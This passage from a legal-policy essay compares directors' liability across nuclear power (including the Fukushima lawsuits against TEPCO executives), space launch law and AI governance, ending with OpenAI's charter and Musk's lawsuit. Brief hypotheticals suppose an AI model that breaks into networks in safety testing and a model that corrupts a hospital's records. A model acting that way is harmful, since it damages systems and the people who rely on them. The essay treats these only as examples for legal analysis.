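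The exception for deliberate harm is very narrow. Under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's text, individuals who intended to cause damage remain personally liable only for damage the operator is not liable for. This could include damage to the reactor itself, since the operator's liability does not cover its own plant. If a saboteur on the board released radiation over a town, the townspeople would still have to claim from the operator, which could then recover the money from the saboteur. The directors who gambled on the pump meant to save money, not to cause nuclear damage, so the operator could recover the compensation from them only if a contract expressly allowed it.

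Shareholders might try to get around this with a derivative suit, alleging that the directors had breached their duties to the company. The directors could reply that the convention forbids the operator to recover its compensation payments by another route. The shareholders would say that directors' duties to their company are a separate matter, and that the company had also lost a reactor. The wording of the convention does not clearly settle this. (Japan is outside the Paris system but has its own channelling law, and TEPCO's shareholders nevertheless sued its directors over Fukushima.)

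In the United States, the neighbour could sue the directors, but the directors would normally lose no money. The insurance and the pool would cover them as well as the pump's maker, and the cap applies to everyone's combined liability.

As with the 1,000 hospitals, a claim against the directors would have added little to the victims' compensation. The main thing channelling removes is the directors' fear of having to pay something themselves, which gives them a reason to listen to the safety manager.

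### Reporting to the regulator

Regulators and prosecutors can replace some of that fear, because channelling applies to compensation and not to punishment. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, if a condition of a British nuclear site licence is breached, the licensee and any person "having duties upon the site" who committed the breach are both guilty of an offence, and an individual convicted in England faces up to two years in prison. A director who helps run the plant might fit that description, but one who only attends board meetings in London probably would not. Prosecutors could still charge that director with consent, connivance or neglect under the 1974 safety law.

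American law comes closer to giving directors a duty that protects the public. The U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), which dates from 1974, applies to "any individual director, or responsible officer" of a company that builds, owns, operates or supplies parts for a nuclear facility. A director who obtains information reasonably indicating a breach of safety rules, or a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, must notify the NRC immediately unless the director knows it has already been adequately informed.

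If the failing pump was such a hazard, every director who heard the safety manager's warning would have had to report it or know that someone else had. A vote to wait until spring would not have changed this, because each director has the duty individually. Discussing the warning in good faith would probably have satisfied Delaware's oversight duty, but the directors would still have broken the reporting law by keeping the warning to themselves.

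The duty has two large gaps. First, it begins only when a director obtains the information, so unlike New Zealand's due diligence duty, it does not require directors to look for that information. Second, directors owe the duty to the NRC, which can fine them for "knowingly and consciously" failing to report, but the provision does not give an injured neighbour a right to damages.

The NRC can use a second rule, 10 CFR 50.5, against individuals. As worded in eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* (1998), it forbids a licensee's employees, contractors and suppliers from intentionally doing anything they know would make the licensee break the NRC's rules, and from submitting information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. The rule does not cover carelessness. It also does not mention directors, so a director with no other job at the company could argue that he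 or she is not an employee. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Failure to notify* partly deals with this by providing a fine for directors and officers who knowingly fail to report a defect and are not subject to the misconduct rule.

The NRC can also ban people from the industry temporarily or permanently, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* records a three-year ban in 2012, though it applied to a former contract supervisor at a plant in Washington State rather than a director. The supervisor had deliberately provided incomplete or inaccurate information.

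The NRC's fines are small. In 2025 it took 71 enforcement actions of the more serious kind against companies and individuals, and 56 of them ended in a notice of violation without a fine. It proposed fines totaling $203,400 that year, none against a company that runs a reactor. The agency sees the high share of notices without fines as a sign that most companies find and correct their own violations. Even so, a director of a large utility would have little to fear from fines this small. A ban is more serious for someone whose whole career is in nuclear power, but perhaps not for a retired banker on the board.

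Pressure from other reactor owners may matter more. They share the cost of any large accident, which could also turn the public against all of them. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and normally keeps its findings private. Trout describes how the institute got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed after its warnings were ignored. It shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, so the directors knew that the regulator had read them too.

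## What happened when Fukushima's directors were taken to court?

Engineers at TEPCO, the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, warned the company of the danger almost three years before the accident. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site and knocked out the power that cooled the reactors. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

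Evacuees sued the company, shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf, and court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three former executives. The company has paid trillions of yen, but the former directors and executives currently owe nothing, and no court has convicted any of them.

### The 15.7-metre estimate

In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters published a forecast for the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast. Over the previous 400 years, three large earthquakes of a kind that causes unusually big tsunamis had struck along the trench, though none off Fukushima. The headquarters' seismologists concluded that the next one could strike anywhere along it. They estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and 6 percent for any particular stretch.

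Other experts and officials disputed the forecast from the start, according to the Tokyo High Court's judgment on the Courts of Japan website. The Cabinet Office preferred that it not be published, and had a caution about the lack of data added to the preface. The headquarters later graded its own estimates of location and probability C on a scale from A to D. In a 2004 survey by TEPCO's industry, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60 percent to the view that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench, and 40 percent to the view that it could strike only where one had struck before. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published the standard method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants in early 2002, and that method assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima.

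In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what the forecast would mean for the plant. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator eventually let the company treat the forecast as a matter for further research.

TEPCO commissioned the calculation in January 2008, during a safety review that the regulator had ordered. It gave a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres. The main buildings of four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the harbour's reference level.

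On June 10, 2008, the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, who had just become a managing director. They said a wall would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out on its own. They also told Muto the forecast had no clear evidence behind it, but that they couldn't refute it and would have to adopt it to pass the regulator's review. Muto asked for more information, including what permits an offshore breakwater would need. That summer he decided to have the Society of Civil Engineers study the forecast before TEPCO committed to any construction.

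The other directors heard less. Muto told Ichiro Takekuro, a vice president, about the plan in August. In February 2009 a manager mentioned at an informal meeting that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, were there, and nobody asked what the figure was based on.

When the tsunami arrived, the plant had no defences against water above the 10-metre level.

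### Evacuees could sue only the company

Japan's 1961 nuclear compensation law makes only the operator liable for nuclear damage, so evacuees cannot sue a director over it, even for gross negligence under article 429 of the Companies Act.

By the end of September 2021, TEPCO had agreed to pay victims a total of 7.08 trillion yen. Individual awards vary widely. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* describes a ruling that gave 44 evacuees a total of 23.5 million yen, an average of about 534,000 yen ($3,750). In Courts of Japan's *福島被ばく損害賠償請求事件* (2025), a suit over radiation exposure, a single claimant won about 100 million yen.

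Many evacuees also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. Slides from the City of Hakodate (2022) report that the dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, considered the 2002 forecast reliable and thought the plant needed watertight buildings until a seawall was ready.

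In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed another group of appeals by evacuees, which left only TEPCO having to pay. *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), from the education ministry (MEXT), lists eight judgments involving 1,904 claimants that became final on the day of the dismissal. The litigation continues. Another group settled with TEPCO in August, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026), and in October the Sendai High Court again ordered the company to pay, according to Caixin's *福島核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

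### Thirteen trillion yen

In November 2011, the shareholders asked TEPCO's auditors to sue the directors. The auditors did not, so the shareholders filed a derivative suit in March 2012.

On July 13, 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. The D&O Diary (2022), a blog about directors' liability, called the award the largest such outcome its writer had ever seen.

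The court found the 2002 forecast credible enough that the directors were obliged to order tsunami defences promptly. It held that the four had put off the decision and that prompt orders would very probably have prevented the accident. The court said they "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", as translated in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The fifth defendant, Akio Komori, had breached the same duty but owed no damages, because his breach began only in about July 2010 and the court wasn't satisfied that work ordered so late would have prevented the accident.

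The award had three parts:

| TEPCO's loss | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Decommissioning the reactors and dealing with contaminated water | 1.6150 |
| Compensation to victims | 7.0834 |
| Decontaminating land and storing the waste | 4.6226 |
| Total | 13.3210 |

More than half of the award was therefore money that TEPCO owed to victims. Under the 1961 law, evacuees could not claim this money from the directors, but the District Court let TEPCO do so. The High Court later reversed the award on other grounds, so it did not have to decide whether TEPCO could make that claim.

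Four people could never have paid such a sum. If each had owned a billion yen (about $7 million), together they could have paid 0.03 percent of it. The order in Courts of Japan (2022) also added interest at 5 percent a year from June 2017. That comes to about 1.8 billion yen a day, so their combined four billion yen would have covered roughly two days' interest. The compensation still had to come from TEPCO, which depends on outside help. TEPCO disclosures list financial assistance from the state-backed compensation fund in each month from August to November 2026.

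Katsumata died in October 2024, while the appeal was pending. His wife and all but one of his children renounced their inheritance. The remaining child accepted it on terms that limited liability for his debts to the value of the estate, so even if the award had survived, his family could not have been made to pay more than he left them.

### The criminal case

Residents and others filed a criminal complaint in 2012. Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens that reviews such decisions voted twice to prosecute Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto. Under Japanese law, two such votes force a trial, and court-appointed lawyers brought the charges in February 2016 (CNIC, *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*).

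The directors were charged with professional negligence causing death and injury. Explosions at the plant and the work to bring it under control had injured 13 people. Another 44 people, patients at a nearby hospital and residents of a care home, had died after long and badly disrupted evacuations, according to 前田 (2023), in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審*.

The appointed lawyers couldn't show that a seawall or other works would have been finished by March 2011, so they argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until it was protected. This made the case harder to win, because the appeal court reasoned that a shutdown is a serious step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, and that executives could be required to take it only if the warning was correspondingly strong. The trial court had acquitted all three executives in 2019, and the appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023.

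On March 5, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto (Katsumata's death had ended the case against him). The judges agreed that the 2002 forecast was not information that would have made the executives recognise a tsunami above the 10-metre level as a realistic possibility. Maeda (前田, 2025), a criminal law professor, supports the result in the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*. Maeda thinks that criminal negligence depends on weighing the value of an activity and the seriousness of the possible harm against how foreseeable the harm was, and that a general sense of unease is not enough.

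One of the Supreme Court judges, Kusano, agreed with the outcome but suggested that the executives could perhaps have been tried for failing to report the 2008 estimate promptly to the government. Kusano thought this failure might have contributed to the deaths and injuries, but nobody had charged the executives with it.

A duty to write to the regulator would have been much easier to justify. A letter doesn't cut off anyone's electricity, so a director can reasonably be expected to send one even when the danger is far from certain. Directors of American nuclear companies already have a similar duty to report safety defects.

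### Why the High Court reversed the award

Three months later, on June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13-trillion-yen award. The shareholders faced a lower standard of proof than the appointed prosecutors, who had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but they lost for much the same reason.

The judges began with a point in the shareholders' favour. The directors needed to foresee only a tsunami slightly above the 10-metre level, not one as big as the one that came, because the plant had no defence against even the smaller one.

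But the judges then asked how strong the warning had to be. The shareholders argued that the directors should have ordered defences straight away, and that making the buildings watertight would have taken only about two years. The High Court replied that if a tsunami could arrive at any moment, running the reactors during that work would be unacceptable, so the only proper order would have been to shut the plant down. The directors were therefore liable only if they had grounds strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who worried more about electricity supplies than about an accident.

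This was a high bar. The same calculation showed water reaching the main buildings at Fukushima Daini, a second plant nearby, so TEPCO would have had to close both. Together they produced about 23 percent of the electricity used in TEPCO's region, and replacement fuel would have cost more than ten times as much per kilowatt-hour. TEPCO would also have had to persuade the regulator, other government bodies and the local authorities, when national policy was to expand nuclear power.

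The court thought the forecast fell well short. Seismologists disagreed about it, disaster planners in the national government and in Fukushima had not used it, and the regulator had not insisted on it. When TEPCO explained its plan for further study to other power companies and outside academics, none of them objected or suggested closing the plant in the meantime. Even the engineers who briefed Muto had felt no urgency. The judges held that, in these circumstances, it was not unreasonable for Muto to check the forecast before acting on it, and that the other directors had no reason to know more than he did.

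The shareholders also alleged that the directors had failed to set up a proper system for managing risk, a claim that resembles one under Delaware's oversight duty. The court rejected it because the shareholders had not specified what system TEPCO should have had, and because it did not think a better system would have made the tsunami foreseeable.

Hiroyuki Kawai, the shareholders' lead lawyer, said the ruling would lead to serious nuclear accidents, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). The Supreme Court had published no decision in the shareholders' case by early December 2026, so the High Court's ruling stands for now.

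### Credible but disputed

The High Court was right that directors can't close a power station whenever an expert worries about it. Under its reasoning, though, the only acceptable response becomes more drastic as the possible accident gets worse, so directors need a more certain warning before they have to do anything at all. A moderately credible warning of a catastrophe may then create a weaker duty than an equally credible warning of a minor accident, which a company could prevent while it kept operating.

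An analysis that TEPCO received in 2004 put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. A later analysis, which arrived just after the accident, put it at slightly under 1 in 10,000. If such a tsunami would have cost TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss was roughly between 130 million and 1.3 billion yen a year. That loss was far too small to justify closing two plants, but it could well have justified installing watertight doors or a backup generator on higher ground. The High Court cautioned that the method behind these probabilities was still immature, and the 13.3 trillion yen excludes much of the harm to evacuees.

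The owner of Tokai No. 2, a nuclear plant further down the coast, did take some precautions of this sort, raising an embankment and fitting waterproof doors and shutters between 2008 and 2009. The High Court discounted this because the owner had not concretely foreseen a tsunami that would overwhelm its site. But a company can take precautions against a danger it thinks unlikely.

The judges were more convincing on causation. They thought nobody before the accident would have relied on watertight buildings alone against five metres of water, and that a seawall would not have been ready in time. Miura's dissent in the case against the state suggests that other judges could disagree, at least about the watertight buildings.

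It is also hard to give much weight to the silence of the regulator and the other companies. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was a "manmade disaster" resulting from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. If the commission was right, we can infer little about the quality of the evidence from the regulator's failure to object. At the company that owned Tokai No. 2, someone had asked in an internal meeting whether it was all right to put things off like this, but the company went along with TEPCO's plan anyway.

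The directors who received the AI safety team's memo would have a weaker excuse than Muto. Their team had watched the model break into networks, while TEPCO's engineers were extrapolating from earthquakes elsewhere. The safety team also wanted a three-month delay rather than the closure of two power stations. If outside experts doubted that the tests reflected ordinary use, the directors could reasonably ask for a second opinion, but launching the model before they got one would be much harder to defend.

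Future nuclear directors in Japan may face a stricter standard. The High Court added that, after Fukushima, courts should consider requiring less specific foresight and holding directors to a heavier duty. How much this will change is unclear. In March 2026, shareholders of another utility, Hokuriku Electric, lost a court bid to stop it from restarting two reactors near the site of a 2024 earthquake. The judge said directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting reactors after experts had examined their safety, according to Kyodo News' *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*.

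## Who must pay when a rocket or satellite harms someone?

Nuclear law makes the operator pay for an accident, but space law holds governments responsible first. During negotiations over the first space treaties in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space and the United States wanted to let them in. They compromised by allowing companies into space but requiring a government to take responsibility for what each company did.

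The result was the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes each country internationally responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Article VII makes a country that launches an object liable if the object damages another country or its people.

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, requires the launching state to pay if its satellite falls on a house or hits an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. If the satellite hits another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. This distinction is sensible because satellite owners chose to take part in a risky activity and the people in the house did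 not.

An object can have several launching states, including the country that paid for the launch and the country whose territory the rocket left from. The victim's government can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

### Two farms on a border

Suppose an American rocket breaks up and its debris destroys two farmhouses, one in Maine and the other just across the border in Canada.

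The Canadian farmer cannot claim under the convention, but Canada can. It may present a claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, but the convention does not require it to. If the two governments have not settled after another year, either can demand a three-member commission, whose award is binding only if both agreed to that in advance. The farmer could instead sue in an American court, but Canada could not then pursue the same loss under the convention.

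The Liability Convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own nationals, so an American farmer in Maine harmed by an American rocket has to rely on American law.

### A reactor falls on Canada

Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on January 24, 1978. Health Canada's page *COSMOS 954* puts the contaminated area at 124,000 square kilometres, almost the size of England. Search teams worked until October but recovered only about 0.1 percent of the power source. All but two of the fragments they found were radioactive, some lethally.

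The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. According to the statement of claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada asked for C$6,041,174.70. As Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain, it left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and it asked for no interest. It also left out the cost of American help. This was the first time one country had claimed against another over a falling space object. (Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper's count of at least 45 earlier cases of debris landing in another country, in which the only casualty was a Cuban cow.)

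Canada and the Soviet Union settled in April 1981, after three rounds of negotiation in 1980. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million without expressly accepting liability. This was about half of what Canada had asked for and 21 percent of what the operation had cost.

All of the money went to the Canadian government, which was reasonable because the claim was for the government's own costs. Canada had originally reserved the right to claim for damage not yet identified, but it gave this up when it accepted the C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite's disintegration. If a trapper had picked up a fragment in 1978 and developed cancer in 1985, Canada could no longer have claimed on the trapper's behalf, and the trapper would have had no say in the settlement.

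The families of people killed in the Boeing crashes were in a similar position when shareholders settled the derivative suit, because someone else owned the claim and decided what it was worth.

### Who pays for an American launch

The United States can owe other countries money for a private company's accident, so it has a strong reason to control who launches. A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch from American territory, and an American company needs one to launch from anywhere else. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the FAA is concerned with public safety rather than mission success. The agency tries to keep the risk to the public to a small fraction of everyday risks, such as the risk traffic poses to pedestrians.

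The company must also carry insurance for the "maximum probable loss", meaning the largest loss to outsiders that the FAA thinks a launch could reasonably cause. The FAA simulates tens of thousands of possible accidents, values each casualty at $3 million, and sets the amount so that the chance of a larger loss is below 1 in 10 million. American companies made 154 launches in 2024. At that rate, if the FAA's estimates are right, losses would exceed the insurance less than once in 65,000 years.

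The required amount is often around $100 million, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), an industry committee's report to the FAA. That would cover about 33 casualties if the accident damaged no property. The committee wants to relax the probability threshold to 1 in 1 million, which would make insurance cheaper but leave more of the rarest disasters uninsured. By law, the FAA cannot require more than $500 million of cover for claims by outsiders.

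The statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* requires the policy to protect the government, the company's contractors and its customers as well as the company itself. Everyone involved in the launch must also waive claims against the others, so if the rocket explodes with a customer's $300 million satellite on board, the customer bears the loss. These waivers do not bind outsiders, so the farmer in Maine can still sue, though only in federal court. Ordinary tort law determines whether the farmer has to prove fault, because the statute sets no rule on this. Canada would not have to prove fault when claiming for the Canadian farmer.

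For claims above the insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, put this at about $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation has since raised it to roughly $4 billion. Cackley testified for GAO that the launch company is responsible for anything above that limit but does not have to insure against it.

Suppose a rocket falls on a town and causes $6 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $100 million, the government could pay the next $4 billion, and the company owes the remaining $1.9 billion.

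The government's share depends on a vote in Congress. Under the procedure reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the president has 90 days to send Congress a plan for compensating the victims once a court decision indicates that liability may exceed the insurance. The Senate must consider the plan within 60 days and may debate it for no more than 10 hours. Because Congress can reject the plan, Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) objects to calling the arrangement "indemnification". The statute also limits a plan to $1.5 billion per accident without mentioning inflation, so the $4 billion figure is open to argument.

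If Congress voted no, the company would owe $5.9 billion. A small launch company would go bankrupt, and most of the victims would go unpaid. After a nuclear accident, the owners of every other American reactor would have to contribute, but rocket companies do not have to pay for each other's accidents.

Nobody knows how Congress would vote on a claim that exceeded a launch company's insurance. No claim had done so by 2012, 24 years after the scheme began, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012). Congress has repeatedly extended the scheme, which now covers companies that apply for a licence by September 30, 2028.

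The American insurance rules also apply only to launches and re-entries. A satellite can stay in orbit for decades before it collides with something or falls, but the insurance broker Gallagher (2026) notes that only a few countries, including Britain, require operators to insure against liability for accidents in orbit.

### Britain limits the bill

Under Britain's Space Industry Act 2018, people injured on the ground in the United Kingdom can claim compensation from the operator without proving that anyone was careless. This gives British victims of a British launch roughly the protection that the Liability Convention gives only to foreigners.

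For foreign claims, section 36 of the Act requires the operator to indemnify the government. The Act originally allowed the regulator to cap this liability but did not require it to. According to Parallel Parliament's *Space Industry Indemnities Bill* (2024), a speaker in a House of Commons debate in May 2024 understood that every spaceflight operator's licence issued so far under the Act contained a cap. Launch companies still wanted certainty. In December 2025 Parliament made the cap mandatory by changing "may" to "must" in the Act, as European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* explains. The change took effect on February 18, 2026.

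A space lawyer quoted in ISS Tracker's *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market* puts the current cap at €60 million and expects it to change. If a rocket from Shetland did €200 million of damage in Norway, Britain would owe Norway the full amount but could recover only €60 million from the operator, leaving British taxpayers to cover the other €140 million. The cap also means that an operator facing a €60 million bill has less to lose from a worse accident, although guidance from the regulator, the CAA, provides for cases in which the limit does not apply.

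France's 2008 space law, unlike both, makes the operator solely liable to third parties, much as channelling does for reactors. As worded, it gives a French victim no claim against the maker of a faulty valve, and probably none against a director. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2025, deals mainly with safety, cybersecurity and the environment, and leaves compensation to national law.

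### What space law asks of directors

Neither treaty mentions company directors. The American statute requires the licence holder, which is normally a company, to buy insurance and obtain waivers. The licence holder also faces the fines, which can reach $100,000 for each violation and each day it continues. In 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX, rather than anyone on its board, a total of $633,009 over two launches.

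Where American launch law deals with individuals, it mostly protects them. eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* extends the government's conditional promise to pay excess claims to those against employees of the launch company and its contractors. If a chief executive carelessly approved a launch and a victim sued over it, the government might pay part of the judgment, but it would not pay for wilful misconduct. The rule does not mention directors, so a director with no other job at the company could not be sure of being covered.

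American launch law does not create a right to sue directors, but it leaves an injured person free to sue them under ordinary tort law. If a launch company's board heard that the rocket's self-destruct system was unreliable and went ahead anyway, people hurt by the debris could argue that each director who voted to launch took part in the wrong. In most countries, neighbours of a nuclear plant could not make this argument against its directors.

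British law imposes more requirements on the people in charge. A licence applicant must be a "fit and proper person", and so must the people who will do the licensed work on its behalf. Regulations made in 2021 require a launch company to appoint named individuals to certain posts, including a safety manager and an "accountable manager" with overall responsibility for complying with the licence. A company could be refused a licence, or lose one, because of who runs it. Under the Outer Space Act 1986, which still covers British companies' space activities abroad, a director can also be guilty of an offence committed by the company if the director consented to it or connived in it, or if it resulted from the director's neglect.

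These are all matters for the regulator or a prosecutor, and none gives a person harmed by falling debris a claim against the accountable manager.

Directors' duties to the company are unlikely to fill the gap. SpaceX, which carries out about five out of every six American launches, is a Texas company. Texas lets companies bar shareholders with small holdings from bringing derivative suits, and SpaceX has done so. Its founder, Elon Musk, controls about 85 percent of the votes.

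### Is space law the closest model for AI?

In a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, a lawyer who specialises in the EU's AI Act asks for $28,000 to begin studying what AI law could learn from commercial space law. The lawyer calls space "the one domain that is structurally isomorphic to frontier AI", lists fiduciary duties among the mechanisms that space law may have developed, and promises a paper on what AI boards can learn from the governance of nuclear and space operators.

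The proposal cites no provision of space law that makes directors owe a duty to people outside the company, and the two treaties and the American launch statute contain none. The British fitness tests come closest, but they do not require anyone to be loyal to the public. The proposal also relies on a 2012 protocol to the Cape Town Convention, which mainly concerns lenders' rights over satellites they have financed. The study might still find something useful elsewhere, such as in the contracts between launch companies and their customers.

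Rocket companies mostly do operate under a clear national jurisdiction, although the wider comparison depends on the idea that neither they nor AI developers do. No country owns outer space, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and under Article VI a government must supervise every private operator. American courts can also reach an AI developer with offices in San Francisco, but unlike a rocket company, it is not covered by a treaty that obliges the United States to license it and to pay for the harm it does abroad.

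The proposal is more convincing in its argument that both industries can hurt people in countries that had no say in their decisions. If an American model corrupted a Toronto hospital's records, a version of the Liability Convention for AI would let Canada claim compensation from the United States without proving that the developer, or anyone else, had been careless.

But copying the convention's terms would disappoint many victims. The convention covers death, injury, harm to health and damage to property, so the Toronto hospital's lost income might not count, and lawyers could argue for years about whether corrupted records are damaged property. A hospital in Ohio would get nothing because the model was American. Neither hospital would find it easier to bring a claim against the directors.

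Compulsory insurance is a more promising rule to borrow, but the American version depends on estimating the maximum probable loss. The FAA can simulate a rocket's accidents because it knows the flight path and roughly how many people live beneath it. Nobody has comparable information about the computer networks that an AI model might break into. Tran, who compares AI with nuclear power, vaccines, finance and environmental harm, argues that both the probability and the severity of AI's risks are indeterminate. Tran also questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly produce a public good, which counts against copying the government's share of the American scheme.

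## Can an AI company bind its own directors to serve humanity?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." No treaty or statute required it to make this commitment. Directors normally owe this duty of loyalty to their company, but the Charter names humanity instead, so a hospital harmed by an AI model might hope to rely on the sentence in court.

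The sentence identifies who should benefit from the duty but omits almost everything else a court would need. "Our" could mean the organisation, its directors or its staff, and the Charter does not mention who may sue or what a judge could order. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how such a broad duty could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". A judge can usually tell when a trustee managing money for two children has cheated them, but it is much harder to tell when an AI developer has been disloyal to eight billion people who want different things.

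The sentence would probably have had no legal effect if an ordinary company had written it. But OpenAI was a charity in 2018, and charity law has long dealt with duties to the public.

### Who can sue for the public?

Suppose a donor leaves $1 million to a charity for research into a rare cancer. The beneficiaries are future patients whom nobody can identify yet, so they can't check whether the charity spends the money properly. English law gave the job of checking to the Crown, and American states gave it to their attorneys general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

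Those beneficiaries mostly cannot sue for themselves. If they could, OpenAI's competitors and anyone else with a grievance could sue it over every decision, and the charity would spend its donations on legal fees.

Courts have made exceptions for small groups of people with a special connection to the charity. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), a federal judge, described California's exceptions in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In 1964 the state's supreme court let trustees of an osteopathic college sue to enforce its charitable purpose, partly because the attorney general could not practically police every charity alone. In 2005 an appeals court extended the right to sue to a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and alleged that the university had not hired anyone qualified.

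The hospital has never given OpenAI money or helped to run it. It could complain to the attorney general, who is not required to act. If the attorney general sued and won, any money would normally go back to the charity.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. By then the founders had realised that building advanced AI would cost more than donors were likely to give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there. It capped investors' profits, though at more than $250 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

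Musk, who had since started a competing AI company, sued in August 2024. He alleged that OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business, in breach of the terms of his donations.

Musk no longer had a role at OpenAI, so his standing to sue had to come from his donations. OpenAI argued that he had given most of the money through intermediaries, which owned it once they received it. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor can enforce conditions attached to a gift, even if it passed through an intermediary. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the court the money came without conditions.

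Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the case went to trial in spring 2026, leaving two of the original 26 claims (Fortune (2026)). On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge accepted the verdict.

Musk had three years to bring the main claim, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. According to the Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on profits, or that he hadn't known about it before then. OpenAI replied that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

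The verdict form required the jurors to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*), so nobody has decided whether OpenAI broke its promises. Musk asked the judge to make this part of the case final so that he could appeal at once, but by August she had not done so. In July she appointed a mediator for the claims that remain open, including the competition claims (MLex, 2026).

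The ruling on standing helps donors who attach conditions to their gifts, but not people injured by a charity's products, and it comes from a single trial judge. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled and up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's own nonprofit, so the hospital would have received nothing even if he had won everything he asked for.

The time limit could cause trouble in other cases, because organisations often abandon a mission gradually. A donor who sues over the first small step may have little to complain about, while one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. (California's attorney general has ten years.)

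### A company with two aims

OpenAI's business and its competitor Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations under Delaware law. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to society that it intends to produce. (California confusingly uses the same name for a type of nonprofit.)

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the benefit named in its charter. A hospital is clearly materially affected if the company's model corrupts its records.

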